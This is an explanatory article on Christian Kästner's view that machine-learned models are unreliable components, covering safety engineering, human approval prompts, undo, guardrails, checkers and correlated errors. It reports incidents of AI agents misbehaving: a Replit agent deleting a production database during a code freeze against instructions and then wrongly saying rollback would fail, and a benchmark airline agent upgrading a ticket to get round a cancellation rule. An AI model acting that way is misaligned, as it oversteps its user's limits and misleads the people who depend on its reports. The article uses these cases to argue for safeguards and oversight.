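# Christian Kästner on Planning for Mistakes in Software Built with Machine Learning

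## Why Kästner treats every model as an unreliable component

Christian Kästner is a professor of software engineering at Carnegie Mellon University. He studies and teaches how to build products around machine-learned models. These components learn from data how to turn an input, such as a camera image or an email, into a prediction. He holds that even the best model will make some mistakes, and that the engineers who build the rest of the product have to keep those mistakes from doing harm.

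He sets this out most fully in a textbook, *Machine Learning in Production* (2025), published by MIT Press in April of that year and also free online. The book grew out of a course that Kästner and Kang (2020) describe in *Teaching Software Engineering for AI-Enabled Systems*. They had noticed that AI courses taught students to raise a model's accuracy on a fixed dataset but paid little attention to what happens once the model goes into a product. The course first ran in autumn 2019, with twelve graduate students, and now has the same title as the book. Kästner taught it with Claire Le Goues in spring 2026. Carnegie Mellon University's *Machine Learning in Production* course page (2026) describes a recent revision towards risk management and AI agents, which are systems in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. The lecture on planning for mistakes came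 in the third week, two days before the one on measuring model quality. The book puts its chapter *Planning for Mistakes* in the part on requirements, so readers reach it before they have designed anything.

Kästner took most of the idea from others. Geoff Hulten's *Building Intelligent Systems* (2018), a guide to machine learning engineering, was required reading in his course from the start, and its chapters on mistakes and user interaction shaped his own. His early slides, *Risk and Planning for Mistakes*, acknowledge his colleague Eunsuk Kang, who designed the course with him and lectured on the same subject in *Risk and Planning for Mistakes II*. Both sources draw on safety engineering, the discipline that grew up around aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants. Some years earlier, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of a safety standard for cars, had already assumed that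 a learned component will sometimes fail. Kästner's own contribution is mainly to ask the developers of ordinary web and phone applications, who have seldom had to think about hazards, to work this way too.

The chapter uses two examples throughout. One is a driverless train, based on London's Docklands Light Railway, with learned models that watch the track and the doors, and the other is an email program that suggests replies, as Gmail does. A wrong prediction can kill someone on the train, while in the email program it will usually just embarrass someone. In both examples, Kästner separates the model's mistake from the system failure that may follow. The camera model makes a mistake if it misses a passenger in the doorway, and the system fails if the doors then close on that passenger. Engineers can do a good deal to prevent such a mistake from causing a failure.

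### The principle

Kästner describes a model as an unreliable component that "may make mistakes for unknown reasons at unknown times". He offers this as a useful abstraction for designers more than as a finding about any particular model. A designer who adopts it assumes that any prediction could be wrong, however accurate the model has been, and asks what the rest of the product will do if it is.

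Kästner treats models as unreliable partly because of why people use machine learning at all. In the book's first chapter, he compares two functions. One computes tax deductions, and its documentation points to the part of the US tax code that determines the right answer. A programmer can test the code against that text, and any difference is a bug in the code. The other function transcribes audio files, and its documentation can do little more than name the task. Nobody knows how to write rules that produce the correct transcript for every recording, so developers train a model instead. They judge it by its average performance on test data and accept from the outset that some answers will be wrong.

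Most of the training problems Kästner lists arise because learning algorithms pick up correlations and generally cannot distinguish which of them reflect a cause. Some correlations are shortcuts. Object detectors have labelled dogs as wolves because the dogs stood in snow, the usual background for wolves in the training photographs. Others come from confounding, where a third factor drives both variables. Several studies of patient data linked male baldness to symptomatic COVID infections, and age plausibly explains both, but a model trained on records that omit age is unlikely to learn this. An algorithm may also reverse cause and effect. Early chess programs reportedly learned from grandmasters' games that giving up the queen wins, because grandmasters tend to do it when they are already about to win.

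A model may also fail on inputs that resemble nothing in its training data. A train's detector may work well on adult pedestrians but fail on a child or a unicyclist because its training pictures contained neither.

Kästner wants engineers to address each of these causes with better data and better tests, but he does not expect them ever to finish. *Planning for Mistakes* (Kästner and Vasilescu, 2025), the autumn 2025 lecture version, reduces the point to a line on a slide: models will eventually make mistakes, "reasons barely matter". That is a little too strong, because the reasons matter a great deal to whoever has to retrain the model, though much less to whoever decides what the train doors should do after a wrong prediction.

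### What an accuracy of 99.995% leaves out

Engineers can usually treat the failure of physical parts as random. A steel axle has some probability of breaking from load or corrosion, largely independent of whether other axles break, so engineers can calculate how much safety a spare adds. Kästner warns against applying the same calculation to models, although reporting accuracy as a percentage makes it tempting. Most trained models are deterministic, so they make the same mistake every time they receive the same input. Different models trained on the same data also tend to rely on the same false correlations, and so to fail together. He gives the example of an obstacle detector that has an average accuracy of 99.99% but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users.

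Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose 1,000,000 passengers pass through the train's doors, 50 of them in wheelchairs, and the detector registers everyone except those 50. Its overall accuracy is 99.995%, but its accuracy for wheelchair users is zero. If the 50 mistakes had been spread randomly across all passengers, the expected number of missed wheelchair users would have been 50 × 0.00005 = 0.0025, or about one in every 400 million passengers.

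The usual remedies, redundancy and testing, are less effective than they seem. A second copy of the same model, given the same images, misses the same 50 people. Two detectors would both miss the same passenger only once in 400 million if they failed independently at this rate. Testing may not reveal the problem either, because a random sample of 10,000 passengers has about a 60% chance of including no wheelchair users, in which case the detector gets a perfect score.

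The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by a committee of experts in the United States, traces such cases to the way models are trained. Learning algorithms usually minimise the average error, which can make a model worse on rare cases in exchange for making it better on common ones. If the rare cases later become common, the error rate rises even though the model hasn't changed. The committee's example is a medical imaging system that was trained on a university hospital's patients and then used in a hospital that treats military veterans or people from rural areas. Kästner draws the same lesson about monitoring, that the mistakes engineers count today may not represent future mistakes in number or in severity. Attackers make the count even less reliable, because someone who finds a sticker that the train's model always mistakes for an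 obstacle can stop the service at will, however accurate the model was in testing.

Many models attach a confidence score to each prediction, but they can be highly confident and wrong, so the train cannot simply trust predictions with high scores. Engineers can calibrate the scores by adjusting them to match observed frequencies, so that about 99% of predictions with a score of 99% are right. Kästner accepts that this allows some careful reasoning with probabilities. The match holds only on average, though. In the invented case, a detector that reported 99.995% confidence for every passenger would be perfectly calibrated over the million, but the 50 people it missed would have received the same score as everyone else.

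### Reliability and safety

In a later chapter called *Safety*, Kästner begins his alternative to relying on accuracy by distinguishing reliability from safety, which people often confuse. Reliability is how rarely a part fails to do what it should, and engineers often express it as the mean time between failures. Safety concerns whether the whole system prevents accidents, meaning unplanned events that cause harm. He counts stress, financial loss and pollution as harms, alongside injury and death.

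Kästner borrows an example from Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety. Thicker walls make a tank of pressurized flammable gas more reliable because it bursts less often. But when it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion more violent. A valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high does more for safety, and it lets the builder use thinner, less reliable walls. Improving a model's accuracy is like thickening the walls. The model makes mistakes less often, but each one can still do as much damage as before.

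A system built from reliable parts can also be unsafe. Even if every part works exactly as specified, an unforeseen interaction, a false assumption about the surroundings, or use in conditions the designers never considered can cause an accident. Kästner therefore denies that a model, or any software by itself, can be safe or unsafe.

Kästner is especially critical of the attention that researchers and companies give to robustness as a safety strategy. Given a model *f*, an input *x*, a distance measure *d* and a small limit *ε*, the prediction for *x* is robust if *f(x′)* = *f(x)* for every input *x′* with *d(x, x′)* < *ε*. For example, a model that recognizes a stop sign in a photograph should still recognize it when the photograph is slightly tilted or blurred. Kästner points out that no nontrivial model meets this condition everywhere, since some inputs always lie right beside the boundary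 between two answers, and that checking a single prediction can take as much computation as several thousand ordinary predictions. He sees a use for the check, for example to decide when a system should switch to a backup. But robustness does not show that a system is safe, because the condition compares the model's output only with its own output on similar inputs, not with the correct answer. A detector that misses wheelchair users in both sharp and blurred images still meets the condition for those images.

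### Whether better models make the planning unnecessary

Kästner thinks models are unlikely to become so reliable that nobody needs to worry about their remaining mistakes, especially where an accident could cause serious harm. He agrees that better models are worth having. Because models keep improving, a developer might reasonably prefer to wait for the next one instead of building safeguards around the present one. The drop in violations from OpenAI's GPT-4o to its later GPT-5, discussed below under guardrails, is some evidence for that view. Kästner even suggests that teams could feed wrong predictions into their own products so that nobody comes to depend on the model being right. This would borrow from chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately breaking parts of a running system to see whether the rest keeps working.

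In the book's first chapter, Kästner also conjectures that developers tend to use machine learning for more ambitious and riskier projects than they would otherwise attempt. If so, they use some of the gain from a better model to take on harder tasks, and the need for planning does not fall as fast as the error rate.

He wrote these passages by mid-2024, and the central claim is a forecast. How well it holds depends on the stakes. For suggested email replies, a much better model could plausibly make further safeguards not worth adding, although mistakes there do little harm partly because the product is designed so that the user has to choose the reply and send it. That is less plausible for trains. The National Academies committee compares the 97.0% accuracy of a leading image classifier with a common requirement for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion. The classifier's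 3% error rate is 30 million times too high. The committee calls a gap of this size ["essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone"](S6).

The comparison is rough because the National Academies survey stops at the end of 2024, the classifier dates from 2019, and labelling photographs is a different job from watching a track. But the argument would still hold if models improved a great deal, because even a model that erred only once in 10,000 predictions would fall short by a factor of 100,000.

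The committee agrees with Kästner on the main point, that learned components will never be perfect and system design has to allow for this. Its members give the examples of radar and lidar sensors that still work when camera-based recognition fails, and a car that slows down when it cannot identify the object ahead. Frueh (2025) reports in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* that the committee's chair, George Pappas, called the development of guardrails the most immediate challenge. Another member, Thomas Dietterich, observed that machine learning researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy while safety engineers worry about the worst case, a difference that the wheelchair problem illustrates.

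Kästner and Kang designed their course to treat models largely as black boxes, but the National Academies committee wants developers to redesign them so that they keep a verified level of accuracy in all the conditions in which the system is meant to operate, report calibrated uncertainty, and come with detectors for unfamiliar inputs. The committee also concedes that those detectors will make mistakes and that some of the assumptions behind them cannot be checked before deployment, so Kästner's case for safeguards outside the model still holds. The committee studied physical systems such as cars, medical robots and the power grid, and did not focus on purely digital ones such as chatbots. It therefore supports his argument about the train, but he has to rely on the analogy for the email program and for language models generally.

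### His view of AI alignment

Kästner closes the safety chapter with the alignment problem, the difficulty of giving an AI system an objective that matches what people want. He regards it as a problem of stating requirements. A delivery robot rewarded only for speed may endanger cyclists because nobody included their safety in the objective. Learning algorithms are good at finding such gaps. One Tetris program learned to pause the game indefinitely to avoid losing.

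For the kind of product the book covers, he considers alignment "not usually a serious safety concern" and expects hazard analysis and careful system design to handle most practical dangers. He still advises teams to include badly chosen objectives in that analysis. He writes that the problem will grow as systems gain autonomy, and that artificial general intelligence, if it ever arrives, could make it an existential risk. That judgement dates from 2024. The 2026 revision of his course covers agents in more depth, and they have more of the autonomy he had in mind.

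## Designs that let people check, refuse and undo

Letting a person check, refuse or override a prediction before it does harm is an obvious safeguard, which Kästner calls a human in the loop. But companies often adopt machine learning to involve people less, whether to save money and time or to spare them tedious work. A designer therefore has to decide how much human attention to ask for, and when.

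### Three ways to use a prediction

In *Planning for Mistakes*, Kästner takes three modes of interaction from Hulten's book. A system can automate an action, such as closing a train's doors without human input. It can prompt people, such as by asking an operator to confirm that the track is clear before the train leaves. Or it can organize, annotate or augment the information people see, such as by highlighting passengers near the doors in the operator's camera feed and leaving the decision to the operator.

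Automation is fast but gives nobody a chance to catch a mistake. Kästner recommends it when the model is very likely to be right, when mistakes do little harm, or when other safeguards can deal with them. He prefers prompts when the model is unsure or a mistake would be harmful, provided the prompts aren't too frequent. Annotation suits predictions that are often wrong or that people aren't sure how to act on. Gmail's suggested replies work this way, since a user who dislikes them all can type something else.

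The choice depends on how often the interaction happens, how much effort it takes, how much a right prediction helps, and how much harm a wrong one does. It also depends on whether users know enough to judge the prediction. A cardholder can easily say whether a purchase was theirs, but a passenger looking at a thermal image could not tell if a smudge is a person.

Designers can also mix the modes. Kästner's train runs mostly by itself, but if an obstacle ahead has not moved within twenty seconds, it prompts a human operator, who may be working remotely. The delay presumably spares the operator from handling obstacles that soon move on their own, such as birds.

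### When a prompt is worth its cost

Kästner lists these factors without a formula. The following calculation is an illustration and not his own. Suppose a model proposes an action and is right with probability *p*, and an uncaught mistake costs *C*. Automating then costs (1 − *p*)*C* per action on average. A prompt costs the user *k* in time and attention every time, but users catch a share *d* of the mistakes, so the average cost is *k* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*C*. If users never refuse a correct proposal, prompting is cheaper when

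*k* < (1 − *p*)*dC*.

With *p* = 0.98, *C* = $50 and *d* = 0.8, a prompt is worthwhile if it costs the user less than $0.80. If users stop paying attention and *d* falls to 0.2, the limit drops to $0.20. An undo button that cuts the cost of a mistake to $2 lowers the limit to about $0.03 even with attentive users, so automation becomes reasonable. A better model also lowers the limit, to $0.08 at *p* = 0.998 with the other original values.

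### What users expect of an imperfect model

Some mistakes in the same product are much easier to recover from than others. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, showed this with an email program that highlights sentences asking for a meeting. Kang listed their paper as optional reading in an earlier version of the course, and by autumn 2025 it was the required reading for the lecture on mistakes.

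The researchers deliberately set the program's accuracy at 50%, because people in a pretest had expected about 75%. They built two versions. Out of 20 emails, one wrongly highlighted eight and missed two meeting requests, while the other wrongly highlighted two and missed eight. The researchers kept answers from 325 of 400 participants, who preferred the version with more false highlights, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Participants put its accuracy at about 71%, compared with 58% for the version that missed more requests, and rated it higher for acceptance, at 5.65 against 5.12 on a seven-point scale. The likely reason is that a reader can ignore a false highlight, but after a missed request has to find the meeting and enter it by hand.

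Kocielnik and his co-authors also tried to prepare people for the mistakes. They tested a gauge showing the 50% accuracy, a table of example sentences with the program's decisions, and a slider for choosing between more false highlights and more missed requests. In a separate study of 150 people, those who saw the gauge were still far too optimistic, expecting about 68% accuracy, compared with 79% among those who didn't see it. In the larger study, these designs raised acceptance of the less popular version from 4.56 to 5.23 but made no significant difference to the other. The slider had the clearest effect, even though the researchers had assigned each person's version at random.

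None of this made people measurably better at handling the emails. Setting expectations may keep users from abandoning an imperfect product, but the study gives no reason to think it helps them catch mistakes. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) extended the work to the short descriptions companies attach to AI agents, such as "empathetic ear", and found that these also shape what people expect of an agent and how they later rate it.

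### How many mistakes people catch

Kästner doubts that people catch mistakes reliably. When prompts are frequent, users develop notification fatigue and dismiss them unread. The lecture slides for *Planning for Mistakes* also warn of complacency, with Tesla's Autopilot as the example, and raise the possibility that some human oversight exists only for compliance or protection from liability. The suspicion is reasonable, because a prompt makes the user responsible for the action whether or not the user is checking, and a company could benefit from that even if *d* were zero.

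Much of the recent evidence comes from coding agents, which ask for permission before they run commands or change files. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so people are probably less careful than the figures suggest. But they do ration their attention sensibly, as 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

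Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully users check them. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. A plan may be easier to judge than a line of code.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment that comes closer to measuring *d*. Each of 1,053 paid testers was shown a clearly dangerous command in place of one ordinary permission prompt, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with notification fatigue, although people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was replacing these prompts with an automated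 check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. Even so, the true refusal rate would have to be several times higher for the prompts to be a dependable safeguard.

People did better in a simulation reported in Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised an assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. The prompts described each action in plain language, and unwanted actions were common, which probably kept people alert. Yan also counted unrequested actions that might do no harm. Most participants allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a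 flight, which many travellers might welcome, while only about a fifth allowed a public post about the trip.

Another group in Yan's study set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The share of overreaching actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far. Yet they felt as much in control as the other participants, so here, as with the slider in the email study, feeling in control is poor evidence that people are protected.

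Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each approval, which costs $0.13 if their time is worth $60 an hour. With the original 98% accuracy and $50 mistakes, a prompt is worth $0.14 at Anthropic's average catch rate, barely more than it costs, and only $0.05 at the late-session rate. If a mistake costs $5,000, a prompt is worthwhile at either rate, though most mistakes still get through and an automated check that catches more of them would help further.

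Users also refuse some correct proposals. In Yan's study, people asked to approve each action blocked 5.9% of the actions the task required. At that rate, once each wrongly refused action costs about $14, asking for approval loses its advantage even for users who catch 80% of mistakes and spend no time on the prompts.

Many experienced users have already moved away from approving every step. The Decoder, reporting on another Anthropic study, wrote that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in a higher share. Of the practitioners Salerno and her co-authors surveyed, 69.2% interrupt or redirect an agent while it works and 52.3% check the result afterwards. Checking afterwards is sound only if they can still reverse what the agent has done.

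### Undo, appeals and permanent harm

Kästner advises designers to automate actions that people can undo, and to make more actions reversible where possible. People can change a temperature chosen by a smart thermostat, and a shop that picks and ships clothes automatically can offer free returns. If a platform wrongly blocks a seller as a bot, the seller cannot reverse the decision alone, so Kästner recommends an appeal to a human reviewer or a way to prove identity with an official document. The seller may still lose income while waiting for an appeal. No design can reverse some harms, such as a passenger's death in a train collision.

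An undo function reduces the harm from a mistake only if someone notices the mistake, the earlier state still exists and the user knows how to restore it. A well-known failure in July 2025 illustrates the last condition. Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building a product with an AI agent from the programming platform Replit. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The agent then generated a message saying that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data by hand anyway.

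The Stack noted that Replit's documentation did describe a rollback that included database changes, but this applied to the development environment, and the lost data was in production. Users should not have to rely on the agent that caused the damage to tell them whether they can repair it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced better rollback, automatic separation of development and production databases, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation matters most, because the code freeze had been only an instruction to the model. A rule in program code can require the user's confirmation whatever the model does, as discussed below under guardrails.

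Lemkin was luckier than many. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the cases where they could tell whether the user recovered, 40% involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. People are more likely to post about disasters than small annoyances, so these shares probably overstate how often mistakes are permanent. They still show that ordinary backups and version histories leave large gaps.

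Zhong and his co-authors built a filesystem, YoloFS, to close some of them. It holds all of an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and it takes a snapshot after each command. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents themselves detected and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. Restoring a snapshot can't make a leaked password secret again, so YoloFS asks the user before an agent reads a sensitive file. This fits Kästner's advice well, because users can undo most of the agent's work and save their limited attention for actions that can't be undone.

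### When nobody is free to answer

Asking first also requires someone to be available. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped and blocked traffic. Waymo's remote staff answer questions from the driving software when a car meets a situation it cannot resolve alone, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). This arrangement is much like Kästner's train and its remote operator.

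Waymo (2025) reports that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation from staff. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage also caused a spike in requests, and the resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. As a hypothetical example, if staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive five, nobody waits long. If 40 a minute arrive, the queue grows by 20 every minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits another ten.

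The earlier calculation misses this problem because it counts each prompt separately and assumes a fixed burden for each. Requests for help can come all at once, just as a model's mistakes can cluster on one kind of passenger. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the cars were blocking one another, so staff who handle each car separately may struggle to clear the jam. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) says hundreds of cars could freeze in an earthquake, flood or fire.

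Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that the company was updating the software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. More staff would also help, but a large enough emergency could still overwhelm them, so a car needs a safe way to wait for help. Kästner's train can usually stop on its fenced track without getting in anyone's way, which a car in the middle of a junction cannot do.

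## Guardrails, fallback modes, redundancy and isolation

The fence along the train's track is a guardrail, a check or limit outside the model that stops a wrong output from becoming a harmful action. It keeps most people and animals off the line, so the obstacle detector has fewer chances to miss one. It also works when no operator is free to answer a prompt.

### Limits and filters

Kästner's train has several other guardrails. In *Planning for Mistakes*, platform doors that open only when a train is in the station keep passengers from falling onto the track, and pressure sensors keep the train's doors from trapping someone the camera model missed. In software, programmers can restrict a prediction to a range of acceptable values, override the model on inputs it often gets wrong, or discard any suggested email reply that contains a banned word. The lecture version of *Planning for Mistakes*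 adds a smart toaster with a maximum toasting time and a thermal fuse.

These limits apply to every prediction, so they work even if nothing detects the model's mistake. But they can't stop a mistake that falls within them. Three minutes may be an acceptable toasting time in general but still burn a thin slice, and a list of banned words doesn't block a cruel reply that uses none of them.

To catch the cruel reply, developers can add a second model as a filter, such as one trained to recognize toxic language. Both models may be wrong about the same reply, but Kästner argues that this is much less likely than a mistake by the first model alone, provided the two are largely independent and do different tasks. The evidence on shared errors below suggests that this condition is hard to meet.

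### Rules in code for AI agents

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), which Kästner co-wrote, compares two ways of supervising an agent. One is to have a second language model judge each action, which makes harmful actions less likely. The other is a symbolic guardrail, an explicit rule in program code, which can make a particular action impossible, but only if someone can state the rule exactly.

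Few people have tried to. The researchers reviewed 80 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, for the security and safety of agents. In 61% the agent received no safety requirements, and in another 24% it received only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". The researchers then analysed the rules of two benchmarks that were more precise, one for an airline's customer service agent and one for a voice assistant in a car. They added a third set of rules for an assistant that handles medical records. Language models drafted this set, partly through an automated hazard analysis.

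Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, and 88 of those needed only simple checks. The most common kind compares a proposed action with the database before the action runs. For example, the airline forbids its agent to cancel a trip if the customer has already flown part of it. In the original benchmark, this rule appears only in the agent's instructions, so the cancellation tool will cancel the trip anyway. A few lines of code can look up the flight and return an error. Code can also require the user's confirmation before an action runs, whether or not the model asks for it. No such check enforced the Replit agent's code freeze.

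The other 33 requirements mostly concern tone, invented information, the order of a conversation or common sense. The airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, but code cannot reliably tell what counts as asking. A developer could easily block compensation until the customer types the exact word "compensation", but this would turn away customers who use other words to ask for their money back.

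The researchers next ran agents on the three benchmarks with and without guardrails. In the runs without guardrails, the same checks recorded violations but did not block anything.

| Agent and model | Requirements that code can enforce | Runs that broke one, without guardrails | Tasks completed, without and with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 42 of 51 | 52% | 36%, 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68%, 70% |
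| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59%, 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59%, 67% |

Without guardrails, 20% to 78% of runs broke an enforceable requirement, depending on the condition. The highest rate came from an agent with only general-purpose tools, on medical tasks designed to trick it. On the airline tasks, GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o but still broke a requirement in one run in five, which is far too many for an airline. The researchers could not classify another 10% of the GPT-5 runs.

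Task success did not fall in any of these comparisons. The airline gains (six tasks out of 50 with GPT-4o and one with GPT-5) are small enough to be chance, but the gain in the car was statistically significant. One likely reason is that a blocked agent receives an error message explaining which rule it broke and can then try something else.

The violation rate with guardrails was zero because the code blocks every action that it would count as a violation. That rate also covers only the rules that the researchers put into code, which for the medical assistant were 23 of 34. They left out the other 11 mainly because those needed clinical knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug. A rule can also depend on bad information. To check that a customer owns a ticket, the airline guardrail compares the owner with a user ID that the agent itself supplies. A real airline would do better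 to take the ID from the customer's login.

All three agents had narrow tasks and few tools, so the rules could be listed in advance. Some OpenAI models released since GPT-5 still break the airline's rules. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 attempted forbidden changes and that four code checks raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the test was small and the result has not been replicated. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested similar checks on the 49 changes in the benchmark's own solutions, and the checks blocked none.

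Some violations are harder to write a rule for. *Soteria* (2026) counted 29 violations over 50 airline tasks by GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model. In one task, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations, and the agent upgraded one of them to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation. The benchmark gave full credit because the reservations ended up cancelled, as expected. A check on the cancellation alone would probably have allowed this, since the ticket was in business class by then. A ban on upgrading before any other change would be too broad, because in another task the benchmark's own solution upgrades a ticket in order to change its flights.

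*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, November 2026) proved that if an agent can run arbitrary programs, no guardrail can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one without also blocking some that behave differently. The proof applies to coding agents whose approved tools include an interpreter, which runs whatever code they write, but not to an agent with a fixed set of narrow tools, such as the airline's.

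### Checkers and graceful degradation

A fixed limit works poorly when the danger depends on circumstances. A speed that is safe on straight track can tip a train over in a tight curve, and a limit low enough for the curve would slow the whole journey. Kästner's answer is the doer-checker pattern, in which a second component monitors the one that acts and intervenes when it detects a problem.

In his example, a learned model (the doer) sets the train's speed. A separate safety controller (the checker) uses a gyro sensor to measure how far the train leans in curves. If the train leans dangerously, the controller overrides the model and brakes.

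The checker measures the effect on the train instead of assessing the speed that the model chose. Assessing the speed would require calculating the right one, and if engineers had a dependable way to do that, they might not need the model. Measuring the effect is much easier, and it works whatever caused the mistake. The lecture slides give a similar example, in which a car's model ignores a slippery patch of road and a monitor detects that the car is leaving its lane and steers it back. The slides recommend simple, transparent logic for the checker, so that engineers can verify it even if they cannot verify the neural network.

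The drawback is that the checker can respond only after the effect has begun. The sideways acceleration that makes a train lean is *v*²/*r*, where *v* is the train's speed and *r* is the radius of the curve. Suppose the radius is 100 metres, the checker brakes at 1.2 m/s² and the danger begins at 2.0 m/s². The train reaches these invented limits at about 11 and 14 metres per second. If it speeds up by 1 metre per second every second inside the curve, the checker has about three seconds to act. But a train that enters the curve at 15 metres per second is in danger immediately, so it also needs a guardrail that limits its speed before the curve.

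Besides braking, a checker can shut the whole system down, but doing so at every fault would often strand the train's passengers. Kästner prefers graceful degradation where possible, which means continuing safely with reduced function or speed. If the train's LiDAR (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) fails, the train can continue using its cameras while running more slowly and keeping further from possible obstacles.

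Running the train more slowly helps a great deal because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A train that decelerates at 1 m/s² needs 200 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, but only 50 metres from 10. If its cameras can recognize an obstacle 80 metres away, the slower train has three seconds to react and still stop in time, while the faster one hits the obstacle. Degradation is simpler in the email program, where people write their own replies if the suggestion service fails.

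These measures depend on detecting the failure. A dead LiDAR is detectable because it sends no data, but a camera model that misses a passenger gives the same output as for an empty doorway. Kästner therefore also suggests checking the inputs. If an image is very dark, blurred or unlike the training data, the train can disregard the prediction and switch to a backup. However, a blur check won't help if the model misses a wheelchair user in a sharp image.

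### Redundancy and shared errors

Engineers can also install redundant parts. With two cameras at the doors, the train can switch to the second when the first breaks, which is called hot standby. Another option is voting. Kästner suggests that the train could use three obstacle detectors and act on the median or the worst of their readings. If it acts on the worst, a single alarm will stop it, which should prevent more collisions but will also cause more unnecessary stops.

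The benefit depends on how often the parts fail together. In the wheelchair example, two detectors that each miss 50 passengers in a million would both miss the same one only 2.5 times in a billion if their errors were independent, but 50 times in a million if they share the blind spot. Many real pairs will lie somewhere in between. For two detectors with the same error rate *p*, and a correlation *ρ* between their errors, the probability that both are wrong is

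*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With a correlation of just 0.01, this comes to about 0.5 in a million, a hundred times better than one detector but 200 times worse than if the errors were independent.

Kästner's warning that independently written software often fails on the same inputs is an old one. In their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Leveson is the safety specialist whose gas tank example Kästner uses. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor.

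The programs were individually very good, and in a million random tests, six never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Three points can lie on a straight line in two arrangements, and more than one student had overlooked the same one. Programs from different universities also failed together, so the teaching at either university cannot explain all the shared failures. Knight and Leveson concluded only that redundancy may deliver less reliability than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

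In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They generated 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 tests in a million, compared with an expected 115. Many programs had the same bug, computing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

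Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But more than half of the single-program average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and two better programs can easily outvote it. Voting helps much less when most of a group shares a bug, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

Language models share errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. The errors of more accurate models matched more often, even when the models came from different companies, so better models may make this kind of redundancy less useful.

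Errors were also correlated across language models in two later studies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Weaker models in the group may account for some of that shortfall. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

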